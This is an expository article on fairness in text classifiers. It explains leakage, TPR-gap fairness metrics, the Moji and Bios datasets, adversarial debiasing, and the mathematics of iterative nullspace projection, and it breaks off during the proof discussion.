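# Iterative Nullspace Projection and FairBatch as Baselines for Debiasing Text Classifiers

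## Group information in text classifiers and how unfairness is measured

A text classifier gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. It may label tweets as happy or sad, or predict a person's occupation from a short biography, as a recruiting system might. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and the text in those examples carries signs of who wrote it or whom it describes, such as the pronouns in a biography or the dialect of a tweet. A classifier trained on such text can work better for one group of people than for another, and researchers have built many debiasing methods to reduce the difference.

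Newer methods are often compared with two of these. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes the directions in a classifier's internal vectors that a linear classifier can use to predict a person's group. FairBatch, which Yuji Roh and colleagues published in 2021, instead changes how often each group appears in training batches. Researchers usually test both alongside adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier against a second network trained to predict the group.

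### What the vector carries

Most neural text classifiers have two parts. An encoder turns the text $x$ into a vector $h$, the representation, and a head, usually the last layer or few layers of the network, predicts the label $y$ from that vector:

$$h = \mathrm{enc}(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{head}(h)$$

The head receives only $h$, not the text. The base version of BERT, a widely used language model, produces 768 numbers per text. DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis fits a sentence, produces 2,304.

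A protected attribute $z$ is a trait, such as gender, race or dialect, that should not affect how the classifier treats people. An encoder can record $z$ without being trained to. Leaving $z$ out of the inputs does not prevent this because other features can predict it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Text contains many such features. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from online biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict the subject's gender from the remaining text. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, where random guessing scores 50%, a simple word-count model reached 65.5% and a recurrent neural network 68.2%. The text still contained words such as "husband" and "mother", and too many other words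 correlate weakly with gender for deleting them all to be feasible.

The same holds for vectors from an encoder trained for another task. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder only to predict the sentiment of tweets. They then trained an "attacker" network to predict from the finished vectors whether a tweet was in African American or Standard American English, their stand-in for the author's race. The attacker was right 64.5% of the time, against 50% for chance, even though race and sentiment were not linked in the training data. With such a link, its accuracy rose to 73.5%. An attacker using DeepMoji's vectors reached 84.7%, about the same as a network trained on the tweets only to tell the two groups apart (83.9%).

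### Two meanings of bias

The word "bias" covers two properties of a text classifier. One is that someone can predict the attribute $z$ from the representation $h$. The usual measure of this is leakage, the accuracy with which a newly trained classifier predicts $z$ from $h$. In Elazar and Goldberg's terms, an attribute has "leaked" if a newly trained classifier can predict it better than chance, and is "guarded" if none can.

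Measured leakage depends on the classifier, or attacker, used to predict the group $z$. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) applies a linear attacker to both the hidden vector and the head's output scores. INLP aims for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts $z$ better than a constant guess. Leakage also depends on the data. If most happy tweets come from one group, an attacker can guess the group fairly well from a vector that encodes only sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested their attacker on balanced data, even when the encoder had learned from skewed data.

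The other property is that the classifier's predictions are wrong more often for one group than for another. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) calls this group bias. FairBatch tries to reduce it, using the gap in training loss between groups as a proxy for the gap in errors.

Leakage and the gap in errors between groups often don't rise and fall together. A head may use only part of the information in its input, so the gap can close while the vector reveals as much about group membership as before. In results on tweets that Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, FairBatch raised a score for equal treatment (defined below) from 61.2 to 90.6 out of 100, while leakage barely changed, from 87.9% to 88.4%. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) reports more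 generally that how easily protected attributes can be decoded from representations is largely uncorrelated with how fairly the model performs.

### Three criteria for fair predictions

To judge whether predictions are fair, we have to decide which rates should match between groups. Three criteria are most common, and a bank's loan decisions can illustrate them. Suppose the bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. Let $y = 1$ mean that the applicant would repay and $\hat{y} = 1$ that the bank approves the loan.

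**Demographic parity** asks for equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=A) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=B)$$

The bank meets demographic parity by approving 50 people from each group, whoever they are. Hardt and colleagues object that this criterion rules out a perfect forecast, which would approve 60 people from A and 40 from B, and that it allows careless treatment of one group. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, repeat a textbook case in which an employer hires from two groups at the same rate, but selects carefully in one and arbitrarily in the other. More of the people hired from the second group are then unsuitable.

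**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares people whose true outcome is the same:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=A,\, y) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=B,\, y), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Suppose the bank approves 80% of those who would repay in each group (48 people from A, 32 from B) and 10% of those who would default (4 from A, 6 from B). These decisions satisfy equalized odds but break demographic parity, because the bank approves 52 of 100 people in A and 38 of 100 in B. A perfect forecast would also satisfy equalized odds, since the bank would approve everyone who would repay and no one who would default.

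**Equal opportunity** keeps only the half of this condition that concerns the favourable outcome:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=A,\, y=1) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=B,\, y=1)$$

The criterion requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. The bank could approve 30 of B's 60 likely defaulters and only 4 of A's 40 without violating it.

Most work on text classifiers applies equal opportunity to every class, because sentiment and occupation have no single favourable label. A classifier should recognise happy tweets equally often for both groups, and do the same for sad tweets. Han and colleagues call this equivalent to equalized odds, which is correct with two classes because the rate of correct answers on each class fixes the rate of wrong answers on it. With 28 occupations, equalized odds is stricter. For example, a classifier could satisfy equal opportunity by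 recognising men and women equally often in every occupation, but violate equalized odds by labelling the female surgeons it misses as nurses and the male ones as physicians.

### The TPR gap and the fairness score

Exact equality hardly ever occurs, so papers report how far a classifier falls short of it. The true positive rate (TPR) of a group in a class is the share of its members in that class whom the classifier labels correctly, and the TPR gap is the difference between the groups:

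$$\mathrm{TPR}_{z,y} = P(\hat{y}=y \mid z,\, y), \qquad \mathrm{GAP}_y = \left|\mathrm{TPR}_{A,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{B,y}\right|$$

In *Bias in Bios*, the word-count classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a recruiter relying on this kind of classifier would make an existing imbalance worse.

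Papers do not all compute the gap in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues subtract one group's rate from the other's, as above. Han and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, add up each group's distance from the overall rate for the class:

$$\mathrm{GAP}_y = \sum_{g} \left|\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_y\right|$$

For two groups the results are identical. Let $p$ be group A's share of the people in class $y$. The overall rate is then a weighted average, $\mathrm{TPR}_y = p\,\mathrm{TPR}_{A,y} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR}_{B,y}$. Group A's distance from it is $(1-p)$ times the difference between the groups, and group B's is $p$ times that difference. Since the two weights add up to one, the distances add up to the difference itself. For the surgeons, the overall rate is $0.854 \times 71 + 0.146 \times 54.5 = 68.6\%$. Men are 2.4 points above it and women 14.1 points below, which adds up to the 16.5-point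 difference between them.

One number per class becomes one number per classifier through the root mean square over the set $C$ of classes, and the fairness score turns the scale round so that higher is better:

$$\mathrm{GAP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \mathrm{GAP}_y^2}, \qquad \text{fairness} = 100 \times (1 - \mathrm{GAP})$$

If a classifier has only two occupations, surgeon with its gap of 16.5 points and another with a gap of 4, the squared gaps are 272.25 and 16. Their mean is 144.1, and its square root is 12.0, so the fairness score is 88.0. The plain average of the gaps is lower, at 10.25, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight. Squaring also removes the sign, so a gap in favour of men in one occupation cannot cancel a gap in favour of women in another.

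The fairness score has three limitations. It weights every class equally, regardless of size. It can also hide a large gap in one class when the gaps in the others are small. If the surgeons' gap of 16.5 points were the only gap among 28 occupations, the score would be 96.9. Finally, it measures only differences between groups, so a classifier that served both groups equally badly would score 100. Papers therefore report accuracy alongside it, and often a combined figure called DTO, the distance of the two scores from an ideal point.

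With more than two groups, the sum of distances no longer reduces to a simple difference, and the scores can't be compared with those for two groups. In *fairlib*, a software library of debiasing methods, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) report a fairness score of 85.1 for an untreated classifier on the biographies, with men and women as the groups. Han and colleagues (2022) split the same kind of data into four groups, by gender and by whether the person's country is wealthy, and their untreated classifier scored 55.5. The gap between the two scores comes largely from how the groups are defined and the distances summed. The sum runs over four distances instead of two, and some groups are tiny. Of the 221 rappers in the training data of Han and colleagues, about two are women from outside the wealthy countries.

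### The tweets and the biographies

Almost all comparisons of these methods on text use two datasets, Moji and Bios.

Moji contains tweets with a happy or sad label and a label for dialect. The tweets come from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, who matched 59.2 million geo-located messages from 2.8 million users to the census figures for the small areas from which people sent them. A statistical model then learned which words go with which population, and scored the language of each message. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets that the model assigned to African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE) with more than 80% confidence. They took the sentiment from emojis in the tweet, which they then deleted from the text. The standard training set has 100,000 tweets, with a further 8,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing.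 Its make-up is artificial:

| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| SAE | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Half the tweets are happy and half are in AAE, but sentiment and dialect are correlated in the training data. A classifier that used only dialect and labeled every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad would get 80% of the training labels right. The more a classifier relies on dialect, the more sad AAE tweets and happy SAE tweets it misclassifies, which creates a TPR gap in both classes. The untreated classifier's fairness score of 61.2 corresponds to a combined gap of almost 39 points.

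The "race" label in Moji is inferred from wording and neighbourhood. Blodgett and colleagues call their census figures a rough proxy, and note that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. Han and colleagues (2021) write that they use only attributes that users have identified themselves, but users did not supply these labels. Moji is also an extreme case for leakage, because the label depends partly on the words of the tweet, and any encoder that represents those words well will tend to encode the label too.

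Bios is closer to a real application. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for passages that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They removed that first sentence, and the classifier must use the remaining text to predict which of 28 occupations the person has. Their set has 397,340 biographies. Later groups had to collect the pages again, and some pages had disappeared, so reported sizes range from about 393,000 to 399,000; Ravfogel and colleagues had 393,423. Roughly 65% of the biographies are used for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. Professors are the largest class with 118,400 biographies and rappers the smallest with 1,406.

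The gender skew in Bios occurs naturally. In the part of the training data for which Han and colleagues (2022) had full labels, women are 46% of all subjects, but 94% of dietitians, 91% of nurses, 15% of surgeons and 10% of rappers. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the larger the share of women in an occupation, the better their classifiers did on women in it relative to men. The correlations were between 0.82 and 0.86 with names and pronouns present, and between 0.71 and 0.74 with them removed.

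The gender label in Bios comes from the pronouns in each biography and has two values. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies gender and leaves out people who do not fit either category. The label describes the subject of the biography, who may not have written it, whereas the dialect label in Moji describes the author's own language.

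## Adversarial debiasing, the method the two are compared with

Adversarial debiasing trains the encoder so that its vectors reveal as little as possible about a person's group. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the protected attribute $z$ from the representation $h$. Each update improves the discriminator and trains the encoder to make the discriminator's predictions worse, while the encoder and head learn to predict the label. Developers discard the discriminator after training, so the finished classifier is no larger than an ordinary one and needs no information about anyone's group.

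The technique comes from image recognition. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted networks trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, to work on another. They trained the network to produce vectors from which a second classifier could not tell the two kinds apart. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, applied the idea to text, where the second classifier tries to predict the writer's private attributes. Later papers on Moji and Bios follow their set-up. The method is still in use, for example in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which applies it to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

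### The objective and gradient reversal

Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the head's loss in predicting the label and $L_{\text{disc}}$ the discriminator's loss in predicting the attribute. Two minimisations run at the same time:

$$\min_{\text{enc},\,\text{head}} \; L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{disc}}, \qquad\qquad \min_{\text{disc}} \; L_{\text{disc}}$$

The head does not affect $L_{\text{disc}}$, so it learns only the task. The encoder affects both losses, and because of the minus sign, raising the discriminator's loss lowers the encoder's objective. Ideally, training ends at a saddle point, where neither side could improve its objective by changing alone.

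Standard training software lowers a single loss, so Ganin and Lempitsky placed a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the discriminator. On the way forward, this layer passes $h$ on unchanged. On the way back, when the software works out how each parameter should change, the layer multiplies the discriminator's gradient by $-\lambda$. With a learning rate $\mu$, the encoder's parameters $\theta$ and the discriminator's parameters $\phi$ then change as follows:

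$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{disc}}}{\partial \theta}\right), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \mu\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{disc}}}{\partial \phi}$$

Without the reversal, the encoder would learn to help the discriminator, and the groups' vectors would move further apart.

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much task performance the encoder loses. Suppose the task gradient for one encoder parameter is 0.3 and the discriminator's gradient is 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the combined gradient is $0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so the parameter still moves in the direction that reduces the task loss, but more slowly. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined gradient is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so the parameter moves in the direction that increases the task loss. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

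### What a new classifier still recovered

Ganin and Lempitsky point out that the discriminator's loss measures how far apart the groups' vectors are only if the discriminator is as good as it could be. Elazar and Goldberg checked this on text by training a recurrent encoder on 166,000 tweets, balanced by label and group, with a discriminator that had one hidden layer. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker, with the same architecture as the discriminator, on the same tweets.

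After 50 passes through the data, the discriminator predicted dialect with 49.0% accuracy, which looks like complete removal. The new attacker reached 56.0%. The pattern was the same when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, and when the attribute was the author's gender or age:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
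|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

In all four cases the discriminator's own accuracy was within four points of 50%. Adversarial training had removed some of the information, but the discriminator's accuracy did not reveal what remained. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the dialect attacker's accuracy was even higher, at 59.7%. When dialect and sentiment were correlated in the training data, adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%.

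A likely reason is that the discriminator learns from vectors that change with every update. The encoder can raise the discriminator's loss by encoding the information in a way that the discriminator's current weights do not detect, whereas a new attacker trains on fixed vectors. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) made a related criticism of Li and colleagues, who had used the same adversary for training and evaluation and so risked overestimating privacy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves, for a simplified setting and under assumptions about which features separate the classes, that the desired encoder is not an equilibrium of the adversarial objective, so training would move away from that encoder even if it started there.

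In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, published a year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned how much the leaked information matters. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the attackers on text from other sources. Without adversarial training, the attacker predicted age correctly for 67.9% of held-out tweets from the original collection, but for only 50.3% to 51.0% of blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. For gender, accuracy fell from 56.8% to between 50.3% and 51.6% on five other sources, two of which were also collections of tweets. After adversarial training, most results on other sources were also near chance, although the age attacker reached 55.1% on blogs.

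Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned correlations peculiar to one sample, which would not bias decisions on new data. This weakens the gender and age results considerably. The correlations did extend to new people within the collection, because the held-out tweets came from authors absent from the training data. The follow-up did not test dialect, the attribute in Moji. The dialect signal may transfer better, since the label itself depends on the words people use, but the unseen tweets in the 59.7% result came from the same corpus, so that result does not show whether the signal transfers to new data. The discriminator had failed to detect the leaked signal, whatever its source, and Barrett and colleagues describe their findings as "orthogonal" to the original paper's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

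### Using several discriminators

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the discriminator. Neither making it larger nor raising $\lambda$ helped on sentiment and dialect. Using five discriminators with different random starting weights lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but training became fragile. Task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten discriminators the classifier never learned the task.

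Different starting weights may not be enough to make discriminators find different things. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, report that the members of such a group tend to learn similar features, so that the group behaves much like a single discriminator. Their method, DAdv, adds a penalty for this overlap. If $H_i$ holds the hidden features that discriminator $i$ computes for a batch of texts, with one row per text, the penalty is

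$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \neq j} \left\lVert H_i^{\top} H_j \right\rVert_F^2$$

Each entry of $H_i^{\top} H_j$ is the product of one feature of discriminator $i$ and one feature of discriminator $j$, summed over the batch. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries, which is zero when every feature of one discriminator is orthogonal to every feature of the other. The encoder then has to hide the attribute from several different ways of detecting it. With three discriminators, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of the TPR gap over ten runs from 3.5 to 1.8 points. But it adds a second weight to tune, $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$, and when this is too large the discriminators underfit and the gap grows again.

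### Giving the discriminator the label

The standard discriminator does not take the class $y$ as input, which causes a problem when class and group are correlated. On Moji's skewed training data, a vector that recorded only sentiment would still let a discriminator predict dialect with 80% accuracy. The encoder could then raise the discriminator's loss only by weakening the sentiment information that the head uses.

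Even if adversarial debiasing made $h$ completely independent of $z$, it would not guarantee equal opportunity. The predictions would also be independent of $z$, which is demographic parity, but the TPRs could still differ. For example, if half of each group's tweets are happy, a classifier that is right about every AAE tweet and wrong about every SAE tweet labels half of each group happy. Its predictions are independent of dialect, but its TPR gap is 100 points in both classes. This is a counterexample to what Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix, that on balanced data a fully guarded representation also ensures equalized odds and equal opportunity.

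Han and colleagues (2022) therefore give the discriminator the true label. An extra layer turns $h$ into

$$h^a = m_{\text{shared}}(h) + m_y(h)$$

where $m_{\text{shared}}$ is a small network used for all classes and $m_y$ is a network used only for texts of class $y$. The discriminator predicts $z$ from $h^a$, so it estimates $P(z \mid h, y)$ instead of $P(z \mid h)$. The true labels are necessary only during training, because developers discard this layer along with the discriminator.

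The entropy of dialect is the lowest average loss that a perfect predictor of dialect can reach. On Moji's training data, it is 1 bit when nothing else is known and 0.72 bits when the sentiment is known. With the standard discriminator, the encoder can therefore raise the discriminator's loss from 0.72 towards 1 bit by blurring sentiment. The label-aware discriminator is given the sentiment, so its loss is at most 0.72 bits if it is optimal. A vector that holds only sentiment already brings the loss to that level, and blurring the sentiment can't raise it further.

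An optimal discriminator reaches this maximum exactly when $h$ is independent of $z$ within each class. Since the head computes its prediction from $h$ alone, the prediction is then independent of $z$ within each class too:

$$h \perp z \mid y \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(\hat{y}=y \mid z, y) = P(\hat{y}=y \mid y)$$

The right-hand side is equal opportunity applied to every class. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, proved a version of this for an adversary that receives the classifier's output and the true label. They assume an optimal adversary and training that converges, but note that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice.

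A simpler way to supply the label is to append it to $h$, but in the discriminator's first layer this only adds a constant for each class and leaves the weights on $h$ the same for all of them. Another is to train one discriminator per class, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) does for two classes. On Bios this means 28 discriminators, which cannot share what they learn. Han and colleagues prefer their own design, although in their results separate discriminators gave slightly fairer models on Bios. The difference was smaller than the spread between runs. Their design also increases the size of the discriminator on Bios from about 181,000 parameters to 5.1 million.

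### Tuning, random seeds and attribute labels

All these variants require training the encoder and discriminator together, and the result depends heavily on $\lambda$. In the DAdv paper's tests on tweets with a single discriminator, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to about 1 narrowed the TPR gap and also increased accuracy, probably because dialect does not predict sentiment in the test set. Above about 16, the model became more biased again. Elazar and Goldberg's classifier stopped learning sentiment altogether at $\lambda = 5$. Suitable values also vary between tasks. For a recommender system, *When Popularity Fails* (2026) reported the best results at 0.001 and unstable training at 0.1.

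Results also depend on the random seed. In Han and colleagues' 2022 experiments on Moji, the accuracy of standard adversarial debiasing had a standard deviation of 10.1 points over five seeds, against 0.5 for the untreated classifier. They searched values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000, and their Moji experiments took about 300 GPU hours across all the methods they compared. *BLIND* (2022), which introduces a debiasing method that needs no attribute labels, reports abandoning adversarial training on its own text task because it was "highly unstable and impractical". *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, found that a larger weight generally made models fairer, except with adversarial debiasing, whose results were scattered. That finding concerns tabular data, since the benchmark's text experiment did not include adversarial debiasing.

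The discriminator also needs examples labelled with the protected attribute, which people may choose not to disclose and privacy rules may protect. In the version of Bios with four groups, only 28% of the biographies have both a gender label and an economic-status label. Standard adversarial training would have to discard the rest.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, solved this by computing the two losses on different data:

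$$\min_{\text{enc},\,\text{head}} \max_{\text{disc}} \; \sum_{i \in D_{\text{main}}} L_{\text{task}}(i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{j \in D_{\text{adv}}} L_{\text{disc}}(j)$$

All examples with a task label go into $D_{\text{main}}$, and those with an attribute label go into $D_{\text{adv}}$. The two sets may overlap but don't have to. On Moji, attribute labels for 10% of the training tweets worked about as well as labels for all of them. With labels for 1%, or 1,000 tweets, the method still reduced the gap but lost more accuracy. Race labels from a separate hate-speech dataset also helped, though less than labels for 1% of the tweets. The label-aware discriminator also requires a task label for every example in $D_{\text{adv}}$. Bios meets this condition, and Han and colleagues used decoupled training on it in 2022, with a somewhat worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

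### Two kinds of baseline

The DAdv experiments give reason to doubt that adversarial debiasing makes a classifier fairer by removing group information. A single discriminator reduced the TPR gap from 31.8 to 13.0 points, but a linear attacker could still predict dialect from the hidden layer with 84.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% before debiasing. Leakage from the hidden layer stayed high partly because DeepMoji was frozen and only the layers above it could change. Leakage from the head's output fell further, from 70.1% to 61.5%.

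INLP and FairBatch help to separate the possible explanations. INLP also removes information, but it does so by direct calculation on finished vectors, without training two networks against each other, a process whose outcome depends on the random seed. If adversarial debiasing does no better than INLP, its joint training and tuning are hard to justify. FairBatch removes no information and only changes the sampling. If it makes a classifier just as fair, removing information was not necessary to reach that level of fairness.

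## How iterative nullspace projection removes linear information

INLP starts from a trained encoder and a set of texts labeled with the attribute to be removed. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the texts' vectors, deletes the direction this classifier uses, and repeats both steps until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing. The output is a fixed matrix $P$, and the task classifier receives $Ph$ instead of a text's original vector $h$.

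### Linear guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness relative to a class of classifiers, such as all networks with one hidden layer. An attribute $z$ is guarded if no classifier in the class can predict it better than always guessing the larger group. For linear guardedness, the class contains all linear classifiers. The vectors should also stay useful, since multiplying them by a matrix of zeros would guard every attribute but remove all other information.

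Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define linear guardedness by loss instead of accuracy. Vectors are linearly guarded in this sense if, for every convex loss $L$, the best linear predictor does no better than the best constant:

$$\inf_{W,\,b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(Wh + b,\; z)\big] \;=\; \inf_{b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(b,\; z)\big]$$

They prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean vector. For two groups,

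$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid z=A] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z=B]$$

One half of the proof shows that if the groups have equal mean vectors, no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than a constant. With a convex loss, replacing each text's score with the average score of its group never raises the expected loss. A linear predictor's average score for a group depends only on the group's mean vector, so if the means are equal, this replacement gives every text the same score.

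The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a quarter of the vectors lie at each of the points $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, with group A at the first two and group B at the other two. Both groups have the mean $(0,0)$, so the vectors are guarded under the loss definition, and logistic regression would assign every point a probability of one half. But the linear rule "A if the coordinates add up to more than 1" classifies three of the four points correctly.

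*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a classifier that always gives the correct group a probability just above one half. Its accuracy is perfect, but its loss is barely lower than that of a constant guess. INLP trains its classifiers on a convex loss and then checks their accuracy, so even when their accuracy falls to chance, another linear classifier might be more accurate.

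### Projecting out one direction

For an attribute with two values, a linear classifier computes the score $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts one group if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Only the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ affects the score. If $w$ has length one, the following projection subtracts that part:

$$P = I - ww^{\top}, \qquad Ph = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The score of the projected vector is $w \cdot Ph + b = (w \cdot h) - (w \cdot h)(w \cdot w) + b = b$. This score is the same for every text, so the classifier now predicts the same group for all of them.

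With $k$ groups, the classifier has a matrix $W$ with one row per group. The row space of $W$ is the set of all linear combinations of its rows, and the nullspace, $N(W) = \{h : Wh = 0\}$, is the set of all vectors orthogonal to every row. Any vector is the sum of a part in the row space, which determines the scores, and a part in the nullspace, which does not affect them. Projecting orthogonally onto the nullspace removes the row-space part. For two groups, the row space is the line through $w$, so the nullspace has one dimension fewer than the representation.

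An orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point of the nullspace, so Ravfogel and colleagues describe it as the least harmful way of disabling a given classifier. Belrose and colleagues found that a non-orthogonal projection can change the vectors less when the goal is to guard an attribute.

### Repeating the projection

The whole algorithm for a binary attribute is short:

1. Start with $P_0 = I$, which leaves the vectors unchanged.
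2. In round $i$, train a linear classifier $w_i$ to predict $z$ from the projected vectors $P_{i-1}h$.
3. Scale $w_i$ to length one and set $P_i = (I - w_i w_i^{\top})\,P_{i-1}$.
4. Stop when the newly trained classifier is no better than chance, and return the last $P_i$.

The second step can use any linear classifier. Users often fix the number of rounds in advance. On the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 100 rounds of logistic regression on word counts and 300 rounds of linear support vector machines (SVMs) on BERT's vectors. The number of rounds is a setting to tune, since extra rounds can narrow the TPR gap further while lowering accuracy on the main task.

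A small example shows why one round is usually not enough. Let the vectors have three coordinates, and let two groups of equal size follow normal distributions with different means. The means differ by $\delta = (2, 2, 0)$. Within each group the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 4 and 1, so the covariance matrix is $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4, 1)$. For such data the best linear classifier has the direction

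$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(\tfrac{2}{1},\; \tfrac{2}{4},\; \tfrac{0}{1}\right) = (2,\; 0.5,\; 0)$$

The groups differ equally in the first two coordinates, but the second is noisier, so the classifier gives it less weight. Projecting out $w$ leaves this difference between the means:

$$\delta - \frac{w \cdot \delta}{w \cdot w}\,w = (2, 2, 0) - \frac{5}{4.25}\,(2,\; 0.5,\; 0) \approx (-0.35,\; 1.41,\; 0)$$

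The first classifier can no longer separate the groups, but their means still differ, so a new one can. The best linear classifier's accuracy has fallen from 87% to about 65%, still above the 50% expected by chance. In the second round, the new classifier's weight vector points along the remaining difference, in the direction $(-0.5, 2, 0)$. Projecting out this direction makes the means equal, because it leaves only the third coordinate, which never differed between the groups.

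INLP removed two dimensions, although the means differed along only one. Removing $\delta$ would have made the means equal in one step and kept two of the three dimensions, which is the idea behind later methods that use a single projection. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, prove the same point for linear regression. If $X$ holds the vectors and $y$ the attribute values, INLP's first direction is $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$, whereas the direction to remove is $X^{\top}y$. The two coincide in special cases. In the example, if all three coordinates had equal variance, $w$ would be parallel to $\delta$ and one round would be enough.

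Repeated rounds are also needed because of how SVMs work. An SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. When a plane can separate them, its direction depends only on the outermost points of each group, as Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. The points further inside, usually the majority, don't affect $w$ and may remain easy to tell apart after the projection. One round guarantees only that no linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found that one round lowered gender-prediction accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%.

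### What the proofs guarantee

Ravfogel and colleagues prove several properties of INLP for binary attributes, chiefly that the classifiers from different rounds are orthogonal, so that $w_i \cdot w_j = 0$. The proof assumes a convex loss and classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent from zero weights. Each update to a linear classifier adds a linear combination of input vectors to its weights. After the first round, all input vectors lie in the nullspace of $w_1$, and so do their linear combinations. Since $w_2$ starts at zero, it stays in that nullspace. If it started at a nonzero value, it could have a component along $w_1$ that the updates would never remove.

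Orthogonality makes the product of two projections simple, because the cross term $w_2 w_2^{\top} w_1 w_1^{\top}$ vanishes:

$$(I - w_2 w_2^{\top})(I - w_1 w_1^{\top}) = I - w_1 w_1^{\top} - w_2 w_2^{\top}$$

The order of the rounds then makes no difference to the product. Applying $P$ twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $P$ is a true projection. It projects onto the intersection of all the nullspaces, so later rounds do not restore any direction that an earlier classifier used.

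If two directions are not orthogonal, removing the second can reintroduce a component along the first. For example, suppose $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The vector $(0, 1)$ has no component along $w_1$, but removing its component along $w_2$ gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which has a component of $-0.5$ along $w_1$.

Multiplying hundreds of matrices also accumulates rounding errors. The code of Ravfogel and colleagues avoids both problems with a formula from the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel, which for binary attributes reads

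$$N(w_1) \cap \dots \cap N(w_n) = N\big(w_1 w_1^{\top} + \dots + w_n w_n^{\top}\big)$$

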